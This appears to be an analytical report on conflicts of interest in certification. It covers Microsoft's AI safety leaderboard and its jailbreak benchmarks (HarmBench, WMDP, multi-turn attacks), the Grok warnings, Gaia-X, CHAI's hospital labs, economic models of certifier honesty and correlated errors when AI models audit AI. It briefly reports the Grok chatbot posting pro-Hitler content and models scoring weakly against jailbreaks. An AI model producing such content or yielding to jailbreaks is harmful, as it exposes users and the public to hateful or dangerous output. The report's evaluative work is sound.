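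The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) measures a model's knowledge of biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. A higher score means more dangerous knowledge, whether or not the model would output it. Microsoft leaves its filters on for this test, and Enkrypt AI objected that this makes the results hard to compare with the others. The objection is probably minor, since Microsoft says its filters do not target those subjects.

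Enkrypt AI also complained that the leaderboard gives no confidence intervals, which is a bigger problem. If Microsoft uses about 400 prompts, as Stanford does, a model with a true attack success rate of 5% could easily score anywhere from 3% to 7%. Several models might be closer together than that, because Stanford marks HarmBench as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models well. (Enkrypt AI was promoting a safety leaderboard of its own, so it had a competitor conflict too. Most of its criticisms of the method can be checked against Microsoft's documentation.)

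Microsoft acknowledges much of this. It warns that no single benchmark can represent a system's full safety, that many benchmarks are saturated or fit the risk poorly, and that scores may make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. It also tells customers to run their own evaluations. Microsoft is more candid here than telecoms bodies are in most of their certification announcements, but a customer who only sorts the table by safety will not see these caveats.

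### What a seller could tilt

Microsoft describes the leaderboard as a curated selection that gives priority to "Azure Direct" models, which it hosts and sells under its own terms. The priority affects which models are listed, not their scores. Microsoft has a sensible reason for it, since it reviews these models internally and supports them, while partners and outside developers typically validate the rest of its catalogue of more than 1,900 models. But leaving out a strong model still raises the rank of every model below it.

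In its note on safety evaluations, Microsoft lists Anthropic's models among the products it has not evaluated. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, compared four leading models' defences against jailbreaks, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was one of the two that held up best. A customer who used only Microsoft's evaluations to find the safest model could therefore miss one of the strongest candidates.

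The choice of test can also change how models rank. Conley and Chang (2026) of Cisco, which sells security products, tested leading closed models in *Proprietary Problems* with single prompts and then with conversations of several turns. The combined results ranked the models differently from either kind of test alone. Microsoft uses single prompts. Nothing in its published method suggests it chose them to favour OpenAI, and they are cheap to run and easy to repeat. But a seller that wanted a different winner could choose from several respectable tests.

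The table separates the choices that outsiders can check from those they mostly have to take on trust.

| Microsoft's choice | How a seller could benefit | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Which models to include | A missing rival cannot outrank anyone | Which models are missing, but not why |
| Which benchmarks count | Another test might produce another winner | Results on other tests, but not why Microsoft rejected them |
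| Direct prompts or jailbreaks | Weak defences stay hidden | The same models under attack, at some expense |
| Filters on or off | Filters can hide differences between models | Both settings, where customers can turn the filters off |
| The score | A seller could misreport it or keep the best of several runs | A fresh run of the public test |
| When to retest | A rival's old, bad score could linger | The date of the evaluation |

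Rerunning HarmBench on one model is not difficult, because the prompts are public and Microsoft lets customers turn off content filtering on individual deployments of many models. Stanford's version also includes each model's response to each prompt, so readers can check whether they agree with the grading.

Some settings are harder to reproduce. Microsoft sells xAI's Grok 4.1 with a safety prompt that customers cannot disable, so an outsider who tests it through Azure is testing the model and the prompt together. Microsoft does not say in its description of the method whether such prompts were in place when it produced its own scores.

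Microsoft's online documentation still described the leaderboard as a public preview in spring 2026. Customers could sort models by safety, quality, estimated cost and throughput (the speed at which a model produces text), and compare up to three side by side. Microsoft had published benchmark results for some models but not all, and these could appear alongside figures from the model's developer, so readers have to check who ran each test. Microsoft advised against using preview features for production work, although the main reason to consult a leaderboard is to choose a model for production.

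### The Grok warnings

In summer 2025 Microsoft reportedly held back Grok 4, a model it could have sold. *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (Çıtak, 2025) relayed a report from The Verge that Microsoft staff had spent July testing the model for safety problems. An unnamed source called some of the early results "very ugly". Microsoft had launched other developers' models quickly, but it planned to offer Grok 4 only to a small number of customers in a private preview. Microsoft declined to comment on the record.

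Microsoft later lifted the restriction and opened Grok 4 to all Foundry customers, with content filters on by default. According to Microsoft's *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry*, this followed a month of work with xAI and a series of safety tests. But Microsoft warned on the product page, *Grok 4* (2025), that the model was "less aligned" than others it had evaluated and sold directly, more likely to produce harmful content, and weaker on safety and jailbreak benchmarks.

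In *grok-4.3*, Microsoft was blunter about the later version, calling it "less safe" than the other Azure Direct models the company had evaluated. It required customers to use both safety instructions and its filtering service, whereas it had only advised this for Grok 4. It added that these safeguards would probably not remove all the risks.

These warnings are better evidence than the reported delay, because Microsoft published them under its own name on the pages where it sells the models. A seller interested only in revenue would have kept quiet. Still, Microsoft had other reasons to be hard on Grok, which weakens the case as evidence of its impartiality. xAI competes with OpenAI, in which Microsoft has invested, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had named Microsoft as a defendant in his lawsuit against OpenAI. The Grok chatbot had also produced a series of pro-Hitler posts just before Grok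 4 came out, so anything similar on Azure would have embarrassed Microsoft immediately. In terms of Langenbucher's reputation argument, outsiders were unusually likely to trace a bad approval back to Microsoft.

The warnings were probably deserved. In July 2026 FAR.AI, which does not sell the models, tested four models and found that Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were the two weaker ones. FAR.AI used a different test and a later version of Grok, so its finding does not directly confirm Microsoft's results, but it makes it less likely that Microsoft was simply being hostile to a rival. Customers would learn far more about Microsoft's impartiality if it issued a similar warning about an OpenAI model that had tested badly.

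Microsoft's warning about Grok 4.3 also doesn't match its description of the leaderboard. In the warning, Microsoft refers customers to a chart that it says shows much higher jailbreak success rates for Grok than for other models. But Microsoft also says the leaderboard's safety scores come from direct prompts with no jailbreaks. Either Microsoft has added tests that it has not documented there, or its warning describes the chart loosely. In both cases, its decisions about Grok seem to have drawn on tougher tests than those it uses for the public ranking.

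By August 2026 Microsoft was selling a newer version, and its page *grok-4.6* did not mention Microsoft's own safety evaluation. The model may have improved enough to need no warning, or Microsoft may have stopped publishing that kind of comparison. Customers cannot tell from the page which explanation is right, a drawback of relying on voluntary disclosure by a seller.

### Gaia-X clearing houses

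Gaia-X, a European initiative for sharing data and cloud services, also lets companies assess the kinds of products they sell. Its labels cover cloud services such as storage and computing power. They do not certify AI models, although its framework can describe related items such as AI training data sets, as InfoQ (2026) noted. Cloud companies run the "clearing houses" that issue Gaia-X compliance credentials. The first two, in March 2023, were run by Aruba, an Italian hosting company, and T-Systems, a German IT company, according to Digitalisation World's *Aruba becomes European node of Gaia-X* (2023). OVHcloud, a French cloud company, now runs one too.

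The Gaia-X association in Brussels writes the rules but operates none of these nodes. A company that wants a credential signs a description of its service in a standard digital format and submits it. The clearing house's software compares the description with the association's criteria. If the description passes, the clearing house issues a "verifiable credential", a digitally signed record that others can check for tampering.

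For basic conformity and the Level 1 label, the check is fully automatic and tests only the form of what the company has declared. Sprenger, in *Gaia-X Digital Clearing Houses (GXDCH)*, gives the example of an email address. The software checks its format, so a false address could still pass. From Level 2, outside assessors or other trusted sources must confirm the claims, and the clearing house checks their proof. Level 3 adds the strictest security requirements and requires the provider to be based in the EU and process the data within the European Economic Area.

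Automation removes most of the opportunity for bias at the lower levels. Operators must provide the compulsory checks for free and under the association's rules, so they have little room to favor themselves or delay a rival, and they lose no fee by rejecting an applicant. They can charge for extras such as help with preparing an application, which could create a fee conflict if a company expected to pass because it had paid for help. But the check is fixed and automatic, so the operator has little scope to be lenient in return for payment.

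A Level 1 label conveys very little because it is the supplier's own declaration in a tidy format. Replacing T-Systems with a fully independent operator would not make that declaration more accurate. InfoQ describes the clearing houses as conformity assessment bodies that independently verify a service's description, but in Sprenger's account the two are separate and the assessment bodies become involved only at Level 2.

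According to Gaia-X, any provider may use any clearing house, so an operator can have its own services checked at a competitor's node. Gaia-X's public description contains no rule requiring this. The association already offers a "load balancer" that automatically distributes requests among the nodes, which could make such a rule easy to apply. It could require operators to use the load balancer for their own products, with their own node excluded. This would matter most at the higher levels, where someone has to decide whether outside evidence is good enough.

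### A trade association that awards the top labels

CISPE, a trade association for cloud infrastructure providers in Europe, has a much wider role than T-Systems or Aruba. Besides running a clearing house, it sits on Gaia-X's board and chairs the committee on policy rules. Gaia-X also accepts several of CISPE's tools as proof that a service meets the criteria, as CISPE (2025) announced in March. The association can therefore influence the criteria, supply some of the accepted evidence and recognise the services that pass.

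In November 2025 CISPE, acting as a clearing house, recognised the first five companies with Level 3 services. ITdaily's *A Label for Sovereignty* names them as Cloud Temple, Thésée Datacenter, Opiquad, OVHcloud and Seeweb, with nine services between them, but does not identify which belong to CISPE. The catalogue is open to non-members, but CISPE had expected most of its 40 members to appear in it, so it was bound to assess companies it represents. OVHcloud now operates its own clearing house but obtained its top label through CISPE, which avoids the most obvious form of self-certification. How independent the check was depends partly on OVHcloud's relationship with CISPE.

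Level 3 requires outside evidence, which limits CISPE's ability to favour a company because it cannot simply accept a declaration, as the software does at Level 1. The criteria create a more serious conflict, because the requirement for an EU base keeps Amazon and Microsoft, the largest rivals of European cloud companies, out of the top level. Both belong to CISPE, as heise online's *The dead live longer* pointed out, but CISPE's rules allow non-EU providers whose annual cloud sales pass its €10 billion threshold to take part only as non-voting observers.

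The requirement has a legitimate purpose. A government may want a provider that no foreign law can force to hand over its data, and a label that ignored the provider's nationality would not help it find one. But the requirement also protects sellers, so it is impossible to tell from the rule alone which motive was stronger. CISPE has also promoted the labels as a source of sales, estimating that European cloud companies would gain €20 billion if a tenth of European cloud purchasing specified them.

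In March 2025, CISPE wanted the catalogue to list more than 1,000 services by the third quarter. In July, CISPE (2025) promised up to 3,000 by November. It invited companies to qualify through self-assessment or outside certification against at least one of seven standards, three of which carried CISPE's name.

By June 2026 the catalogue contained just over 600 services, 14 of them at Level 3, according to Gaia-X (2026). Without a count of rejected applications, the shortfall against the target is weak evidence of strictness, because slow demand or a backlog could also explain it. The small number at Level 3 is a little more encouraging, though it is probably low mainly because outside assessment costs money and takes time.

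### The plan for hospital AI laboratories

American hospitals that build and use AI were going to test other companies' AI products. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is a non-profit whose members include large hospital systems, technology companies and startups. In December 2023, its leaders published a proposal in a medical journal for a national network of "assurance laboratories". The laboratories would check a model's accuracy and bias for a particular use, examine how it performs for different groups of patients, and in some cases simulate how staff would use it.

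CHAI later envisaged about 30 laboratories around the country, each with data from local patients. A company whose model would mainly serve Black patients in cities, for instance, could have it tested on new data from such patients. Hospitals have an advantage as testers because they already have the records, the doctors and the experience of seeing software fail on a ward. An outside testing company would have to get all of these from hospitals.

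Duke, Mayo Clinic and Stanford, all founding members of CHAI, were also among the most prolific developers of medical algorithms, according to a source in Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI members hash out remaining questions about AI assurance labs*. John Halamka, the president of Mayo Clinic Platform, who co-wrote the proposal, had already said in March 2024 that Mayo's laboratory tested both commercial algorithms and ones Mayo had developed. Fox's *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs* reported his statement in covering the growing opposition to the plan.

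Such a laboratory could have all three conflicts at once if it collected a fee from the developer, worked for a hospital that already used the product, and belonged to an institution with a competing product. A startup had the most reason to worry about the last conflict, because it might have to let a rival see how its model worked in order to get it tested. At CHAI's meeting in October 2024, participants reported that both companies and hospitals feared for their intellectual property if a laboratory was part of a competing institution.

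Investors and members of Congress also objected. The venture capital firm a16z, which funds health startups, was among the critics who argued that established organisations dominated CHAI's leadership and would gain control over who could enter the market. Republican lawmakers warned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in a June 2024 letter against outsourcing its work to CHAI. Late that year, four Republican members of Congress wrote to the health department that they were "particularly troubled" by the idea of fee-based laboratories made up of competing companies. One of the four, Mariannette Miller-Meeks, had earlier said that the arrangement did not "pass the smell test". The critics, most obviously a16z, had interests of their own, but the conflict of interest they described was real.

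CHAI denied that large members such as Google and Microsoft would validate the products of smaller competitors. But existing AI companies, hospital systems and university medical centres were still likely to run the laboratories, so the denial did little to address concerns about conflicts of interest. CHAI also looked to disclosure, with one of its staff citing manufacturing, where some laboratories create and validate their own products but must make very detailed disclosures.

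If a hospital discloses that it is testing its own algorithm, a buyer can treat a good result with suspicion. Disclosure does much less for a startup when a competitor delays its application. Barring laboratories from testing products that compete with their parent hospital's own would have helped more, though it might have excluded the hospitals with the most expertise.

The members also disagreed about who should pay. A developer that paid might expect approval in return. Charging the hospital buying the product would ease that pressure, but rural hospitals could not afford to pay. One doctor suggested splitting the cost. About 80 people were debating these basic questions in October 2024, when CHAI was promising to have its first two laboratories running by the end of the year.

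### Why CHAI dropped the laboratories

CHAI very probably never certified a laboratory. *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*, a detailed history of the project in Fierce Healthcare, names no laboratory that received CHAI's certification. It mentions the two promised for the end of 2024 but does not report that either was certified. Some 32 organisations had expressed interest, and the University of Massachusetts medical school and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, had launched a laboratory of their own in March 2024, as Mayo had earlier. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, told the magazine that the idea collapsed around the start of President Trump's second term, in January 2025.

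CHAI's next steps have made this more confusing. In May 2025 it announced a partnership with BeeKeeper AI to test heart failure models from different vendors. The Icahn and Morehouse medical schools supplied patient data, and BeeKeeper provided the secure system in which the models would run. Fierce Healthcare reported at the time that the laboratory effort had finally begun. Anderson told members in June that the laboratories were "not dead", but he later called the original concept a misstep.

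CHAI did certify some companies for a different job, as "assurance resource providers", most of which sell software that helps hospitals track the AI they already use. One of them, Signal1, signed a certification agreement in October 2025. In February 2026 CHAI told these companies to stop calling themselves certified immediately, because it was renaming the programme. Some startups had agreed to share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee, according to one of them. If any of those startups were among the vetted companies, CHAI stood to gain from the business its approval brought them.

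The public break between CHAI and the health department came roughly nine months after the end of the laboratories, so it cannot explain why they ended. In October 2025 the department's deputy secretary, Jim O'Neill, and the head of the FDA, Marty Makary, accused CHAI in a newspaper article of acting as a "quasi-regulatory" body and of being too close to the Biden administration to be impartial. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, called CHAI a "cartel". Microsoft and Amazon then left the coalition. The attack surprised Anderson, who had been meeting officials of the new administration for months.

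Anderson's own explanation is weak demand. CHAI had assumed hospitals most wanted help testing AI before they bought it, but he said they turned out to care more about monitoring it afterwards. One of the country's best-funded hospitals told him it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. This explanation is convenient for CHAI, because misreading the market is less embarrassing than designing a certifier with conflicts of interest, but the October meeting supports it. Participants could not settle who the main customer was, and they doubted that a laboratory specialising in one kind of product could cover its costs.

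Conflict of interest may have been part of the reason that demand was weak. Developers might avoid a certifier if they fear showing their models to a competitor, and hospitals might do so if they doubt a verdict the seller paid for. The political objections of 2024 also made the new administration less likely to give official backing, which could have helped a voluntary scheme with no settled source of income. No member has said publicly that it stayed away for these reasons, so the evidence doesn't show exactly how much the conflicts contributed. On the record so far, weak demand was the main cause, and the conflicts made it worse.

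Some demand for outside testing remained. The American Heart Association is developing a smaller laboratory with the company Dandelion Health to validate AI that predicts heart disease and related conditions. The association doesn't run hospitals, so a startup that submits a model there would at least not be giving it to a hospital system with a rival product.

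## Economic models of a certifier with its own stake

CHAI dropped its laboratories before there was any evidence of how a hospital would assess its own algorithm or a rival's. Economists have modeled what a profit-seeking certifier would do in similar positions. Their models mostly concern auditors, product testers and credit rating agencies, which collect fees from the companies they assess but do not use the products. The models therefore best explain the conflict of interest created by fees, and applying them to a certifier that also deploys AI means adding its stake as a deployer.

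Most of these models are based on the reputation argument Langenbucher set out: a certifier stays honest if its expected loss from exposure (pR) exceeds the income it would lose by refusing to certify the client (F). But a certifier that never lies can still be of little use to buyers.

### Honest certificates that reveal very little

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studied a certifier that can find out a product's quality and chooses how much to reveal about it. In a class of markets, a monopoly certifier profits most by revealing only whether quality meets a minimum standard, and it can still take a large share of the gains from trade.

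A monopoly certifier can capture sellers' revenue with a certificate that gives buyers no information about quality. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, sellers know their own quality, and buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. Without a certifier, every product sells for 0.5. A monopolist then offers, for a fee of 0.5, a certificate that proves only that the seller applied. If buyers assume that any seller without one has the worst product, an uncertified product sells for nothing, so practically every seller applies. Buyers correctly expect average quality from a certified product and pay 0.5, all of which goes to the certifier. Celik and Strausz (2026), in *Informative Certification*, derive the same result in their own model and call such certification "purely rent-extracting".

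The result assumes a monopoly certifier that keeps to its announced rule and buyers who draw the right conclusions from it. Lizzeri also showed that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, Albano and Lizzeri (2001) found that when sellers can choose the quality of their products, a certifier raises it, but not to the level that fully informed buyers would get. Still, a certificate that almost every applicant receives, as may be true of SDAIA's, need not involve dishonesty.

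In *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification*, Pollrich and Strausz (2023) proved that a certifier required to charge the same fee whatever the result can earn just as much as before by making its grades coarser. Trade is equally efficient, but buyers learn less. A regulator that wants informative certificates therefore has to set rules for disclosure as well as fees.

Celik and Strausz bring the theory closer to AI by dropping the assumption that sellers fully know their own quality. An AI developer often doesn't know how its system will behave in a hospital or a telephone network, so new tests matter more than its existing beliefs. In Celik and Strausz's model, a monopoly certifier offers a menu of certificates, and sellers reveal everything they know by which one they choose. But the certifier supplies too little new test data, even though testing costs it nothing.

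The certifier limits testing for its cheaper certificate because strong sellers gain most from an accurate test. If the cheaper certificate included one, strong sellers would buy it instead of the expensive certificate unless the certifier cut its prices. In one worked case, the certifier runs no informative tests at all. TM Forum's product certificates, which involve no independent testing, resemble this outcome, but one contract is not enough to establish that TM Forum had the same reason. Celik and Strausz conclude that regulators should focus on getting certifiers to produce new information.

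### When a certifier can lie

*Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) models a certifier that can take bribes. In each period a new producer arrives with one item of random quality between 0 and 1. The certifier charges a fee f, spends c on an inspection and announces the result. It can instead skip the inspection and sell the top grade for a bribe. Buyers discover the true quality when they use the item, and after one false grade they never trust that certifier again.

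At a fee of f, only producers with quality above 2f apply, so an honest certifier earns (1 − 2f)(f − c) per period on average. The most dangerous bribe is 1 − f. It is worth λ(1 − f) to the certifier, where λ is at most 1 and allows for the value that a hidden payment loses on the way. If δ is the value today of one unit of income next period, honesty is sustainable when:

δ/(1 − δ) × (1 − 2f)(f − c) ≥ λ(1 − f)

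The left side is the future income from honest work, and the right side is today's bribe. If inspections are free, bribes keep their full value, and the fee is 0.25, which maximises honest profit, the certifier must value next period's income at 86% or more of today's to stay honest. Strausz finds, surprisingly, that a fee above the monopoly level can make honesty easier, because it raises the price of uncertified goods and so reduces the bribe their producers will pay. In this example, the best possible fee lowers the requirement only to 85%, while making bribes half as valuable lowers it to 75%.

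Competition makes honesty harder to sustain. If two certifiers split the work evenly, each has half as much future income to lose, and the requirement at the same fee rises to 92%. Strausz concludes that honest certification tends towards monopoly. The same logic explains why outside certifiers exist. A producer that vouches for its own goods risks only its own future sales, while an outside certifier risks its fees from every producer. With the figures above, the outside certifier is easier to keep honest once at least three producers take turns in the market.

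An organisation that certifies its own product is the extreme case, with λ equal to 1, because no value is lost when it bribes itself. Strausz gives the example of Sony Pictures, which was fined $325,000 in 2002 for inventing favourable reviews of its own films and attributing them to a real newspaper. A large deployer also has less to lose as a certifier than a specialist does. Certification fees would be a small part of a national telecoms operator's income, so the threat of losing them would do little to deter it. It might also lose telephone customers after a scandal, but only if they could switch to another operator.

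Strausz also warned that the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, the 2002 US law that separated auditing from consulting, might backfire by reducing the income a dishonest auditor stands to lose. Langenbucher had the opposite concern, that consulting makes a client too valuable for the auditor to fail. Both can be right, because consulting for the client under assessment gives the auditor more reason to be lenient now, while consulting for other companies adds to the income it could later lose by being dishonest. ISO/IEC 42006 bars certifiers from advising their own certification clients but not other companies, so it mainly removes the harmful kind of consulting.

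The assumption that fits AI worst is that buyers always discover a false grade. If they noticed only one in five false grades, the 86% in the example would become 97%. Strausz acknowledges that imperfect detection requires a more complicated theory, since buyers could no longer be certain whether a certifier had cheated.

### Trusting buyers

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models a rating agency that receives an imperfect signal about whether an investment is good or bad, then tells the issuer what rating it would give. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published, so the agency earns nothing from an honest bad rating. Some investors understand this arrangement, while others never suspect a conflict and take every rating at face value.

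The agency inflates a rating when its fee exceeds the expected loss from damage to its reputation. Suppose its signals are right 90% of the time, bad investments default 20% of the time, and exposure would mean a loss of 10. After a bad signal, the expected loss from giving a good rating is 0.9 × 0.2 × 10, or 1.8, so the agency would give one for a fee of 2. The model makes exposure easy by assuming that investors can tell after a default whether the agency lied. The paper calls this assumption "somewhat extreme".

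When more investors trust ratings, an inflated rating is worth more to the issuer, and the agency can charge a higher fee for it. Sophisticated investors learn nothing from such a rating and trusting investors buy too much, so the market does worse than it would without an agency. Inflated ratings are more likely in booms, because more investors are trusting and fewer defaults expose the inflation. AI certification may now be in a similar phase, with many first-time buyers and failures that are hard to trace.

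Bolton and colleagues find that, under a broad range of conditions, one rating agency serves the market better than two, because an issuer with two to choose from can publish only the ratings it likes. Lizzeri reaches a different result with a certifier that can withhold information but cannot lie. Competition can force a secretive certifier to disclose more, but it can also let the seller of a bad product try another certifier. For AI, the second effect probably matters more, as long as buyers seldom trace a failure back to a false pass.

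In this model, an upfront fee that does not depend on the rating removes the agency's incentive to inflate it. Issuers can still shop around unless every rating is published, and an agency that has already been paid may be careless, so Bolton and colleagues also favour compulsory disclosure and oversight of methods. TM Forum lets companies keep disappointing results unpublished, so changing when they pay would not stop them from publishing only the results they like.

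Changing who pays the certifier can still leave it with bad incentives. *Both eyes open* (2023) models a market in which governments pay private regulators to check AI companies. In the model, paying a regulator unless it misses unsafe behaviour makes a healthy market possible. Paying it only when it catches unsafe behaviour destabilises the market, probably because a regulator whose vigilance deters everyone would catch nobody and earn nothing.

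### Adding the deployer's stake

None of these payment rules affects what a certifier gains or loses as a user of the product, and that can matter a lot. In a simple example with arbitrary units, a false pass earns the certifier a fee of 1 and carries a 0.2 chance of a reputation loss of 10. The expected loss of 2 exceeds the fee, so on these figures alone the certifier does better by being honest.

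If the certifier also runs the product in its own network, refusing certification means it has to replace its own system, at a cost of 3. A false pass is now worth 4, the fee of 1 plus the avoided replacement cost of 3. The expected loss is still 2, so the certifier does better by passing the faulty product.

The answer changes again if the fault would hurt the certifier itself. If the certifier expects to bear 4 in failure costs from the product it keeps running, a false pass costs it 6 in total and gains it only 4. In general, the certifier does better by reporting honestly when pR + H is greater than F + S, where S is the cost of replacing its own system and H is the harm it would bear.

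| Decision | Gain | Expected cost | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a faulty product the certifier does not use | 1 | 2 | Refusing it |
| Pass a faulty product it would otherwise have to replace | 4 | 2 | Passing it |
| The same, when the certifier bears the failures | 4 | 6 | Refusing it |
| Refuse a sound product from a rival | 2 | 1.5 | Refusing it |

A certifier's own use of AI helps when the certifier bears the harm from faults, but hurts when captive users bear it. A telecom operator loses money directly if faulty AI wrecks its billing system. If the AI blocks legitimate calls by customers who have no other network, those customers bear most of the loss. Liability, compulsory refunds and easy switching between providers shift some of that loss back to the operator, so its own experience with the AI becomes a better safeguard.

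Even then, the certifier may be able to protect its own network from a product it falsely passes. Suppose this costs 1, perhaps for an extra filter that other buyers don't get. The false pass then costs the certifier 3 instead of 6 and is profitable again. A certifier's own use of a product is therefore more reassuring if it runs the product exactly as certified.

A similar idea in finance is for a rating agency to invest its own money in what it rates. Bongaerts modelled this in a European Central Bank working paper and found that the stake encourages accurate screening. But such raters attract little demand, because agencies that issuers pay can cater better to issuers. A deployer that certifies strictly could have the same trouble finding applicants if certification is voluntary.

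In the last row of the table, the rival's product is sound. By refusing to certify it, the certifier protects 2 in profit but loses the fee of 1 and an expected 0.5 from a successful appeal, which leaves it 0.5 better off than if it had passed the product. Passing it honestly would be more profitable only if the expected loss on appeal more than doubled.

The certifier may find delay even more attractive than refusal. If delay protects 1 unit of profit and the applicant still pays the fee, the certifier gains 1 unit, and there may be no decision to appeal. An appeal procedure that covers only refusals would not address such delays, so it also needs deadlines.

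None of the models shows how large these terms are in practice, and their sizes can change the result. If replacing the certifier's system cost 0.9 instead of 3, for example, the certifier would still do better by being honest even if other users bore all the harm. Evidence of the sizes has to come from observed behaviour, such as measured bias in credit ratings, the record of banks that underwrite securities for companies they also lend to, or an experiment with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

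### Shared components

In the examples where the certifier has a deployer's stake, it knows whether the product is sound and decides what to do about it. But a certifier that tests AI with AI may never notice a fault. If it also deploys AI, it is likely to test with models and cloud services it already has, and some of these may also be part of the product under test.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply a standard formula to this problem. Let pA be the probability that the audited system misses a fault, pB the probability that the certifier's AI misses it, and r the correlation between their misses. The probability that both miss it is:

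pA·pB + r·√(pA(1−pA)pB(1−pB))

If the audited system and the certifier each miss 10% of faults and their errors are unrelated, 1% of faults get past both. If their errors have a correlation of r = 0.5, 5.5% do. At r = 1, 10% do, and the certifier adds nothing. Of the faults that the audited system misses, a certifier with unrelated errors would catch 90%, while one with a correlation of 0.5 would catch only 45%. These results don't depend on a fee or a motive to cheat. Internal separation doesn't help if both departments use the same model, and neither does structural separation if the new certifier rents that model.

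Using a different vendor helps less than one might hope, because different models' errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine AI models from seven families judged the relation between short pieces of text, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.33 to 0.39, depending on the data set, so the nine judges were worth about two independent votes. On one set of 1,000 items, all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

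A correlation of 0.39 would put the joint miss rate in the example at about 4.5%. But Kohli's judges, which included older models such as GPT-4o, were doing language tasks on which people often disagree. The correlation for faults in a network or a medical device could be higher or lower.

It is also unclear how much a second or third certifier would add. Ghanem and Al-Bander consider a case where each reviewer misses 10% of faults and the correlation between reviewers' misses is about 0.44. If the correlation comes from a blind spot that all reviewers share, nine reviewers would still all miss 4.6% of faults. If it comes from some faults being harder to find, nine reviewers could all miss only 0.9%. Data on pairs of reviewers cannot distinguish these cases, so a test would need groups of three or more.

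Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on control, shared components and evidence.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Components shared with the audited system | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators | Same model, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs the provider could alter |
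| 2 | A separate firm that the audited party pays | Different model family, vendor and tools, with at most a shared cloud | Signed records that reveal later tampering |
| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor | No shared AI model, with independent access to the data | Records from secured hardware or verifiable computation |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three grades. A regulator-appointed auditor gets 0 if it runs the audited system's own model on that system's reports. If a supplier won't disclose which components it uses, the grade for shared components cannot exceed 1. This rule is sensible for AI, where a product may depend on a model its buyer cannot identify.

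Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate what share of faults different audits would find and report. In the worst case, an outside firm using the audited system's model family reports 8.9%. An internal team with other vendors' models, fixed rule-based checks and secured records reports 51.6%. They assume the inputs, including a 90% share of common-cause misses for auditors in the same model family, and warn against treating the results as detection rates for real systems. The comparison still shows how an outside auditor could perform worse than an internal one.

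It also shows a weakness in the overall grade. The internal team gets a 1 because of who controls it, while an audit that gets a 2 on every scale finds only 45.8% in the worst case. Buyers would do better to look at all three grades.

For a dual-role certifier, a larger gap in the scale is that it does not cover whether the auditor sells a competing product. It grades control by who runs, appoints and pays the auditor, so a hospital laboratory testing a rival's algorithm for a fee could get 2 out of 3. The calculations would not reveal the problem either, because they count only missed faults, not cases where an auditor wrongly faults a sound product.

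## Experiments and covert tests of certifiers

The models show when a certifier has a reason to pass a bad product, but a certifier with no such reason may still pass one by checking badly. Bias and carelessness need different remedies. Moving certification to an independent body does nothing about a reviewer who never opens the file, and a longer checklist may do little about a reviewer who wants the product to pass.

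A careless certifier passes bad products from anybody, so to detect bias a researcher has to change the certifier's interest while keeping the products the same. Covert tests rarely do this. The tester usually submits something that should fail and records whether it passes, which shows how well the certifier checks but not why. An experiment on environmental auditors in India is much better evidence of bias because the researchers randomly changed the auditors' interest.

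### A different paymaster for auditors in Gujarat

In the state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential for pollution must submit an environmental audit to the state regulator every year. Each factory chooses and pays its own audit firm. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and report the readings. The system had many formal safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, each team needed degrees in four relevant subjects, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its licence.

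Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that needed this kind of audit, most of them textile factories. For 240 plants, the control group, nothing changed. For the other 233, which the researchers picked at random, four things did:

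- The researchers assigned an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), whatever it reported. Control plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, which was probably less than a proper audit cost.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced.
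- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at some control plants, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements in both groups.

Auditors in the control group mostly reported what their clients needed. For particulate matter, the soot and dust from a plant's boiler, they reported 93% of plants within the legal limit and 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found 59% of the plants over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. Some auditors probably never took the readings, given how little they charged.

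The new arrangement cut false "compliant" readings by about 80%, to roughly 5% of all readings. But auditors at plants in the treatment group still reported 39% of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, where the colleges found only 14%.

Several audit firms worked in both groups, and the same firm reported violations more often at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't come from choosing better auditors. This counts against relying mainly on accreditation, which examines the certifier. In Gujarat, qualified, licensed firms were falsifying the numbers, and they became more honest when someone other than the plant chose, paid and checked them.

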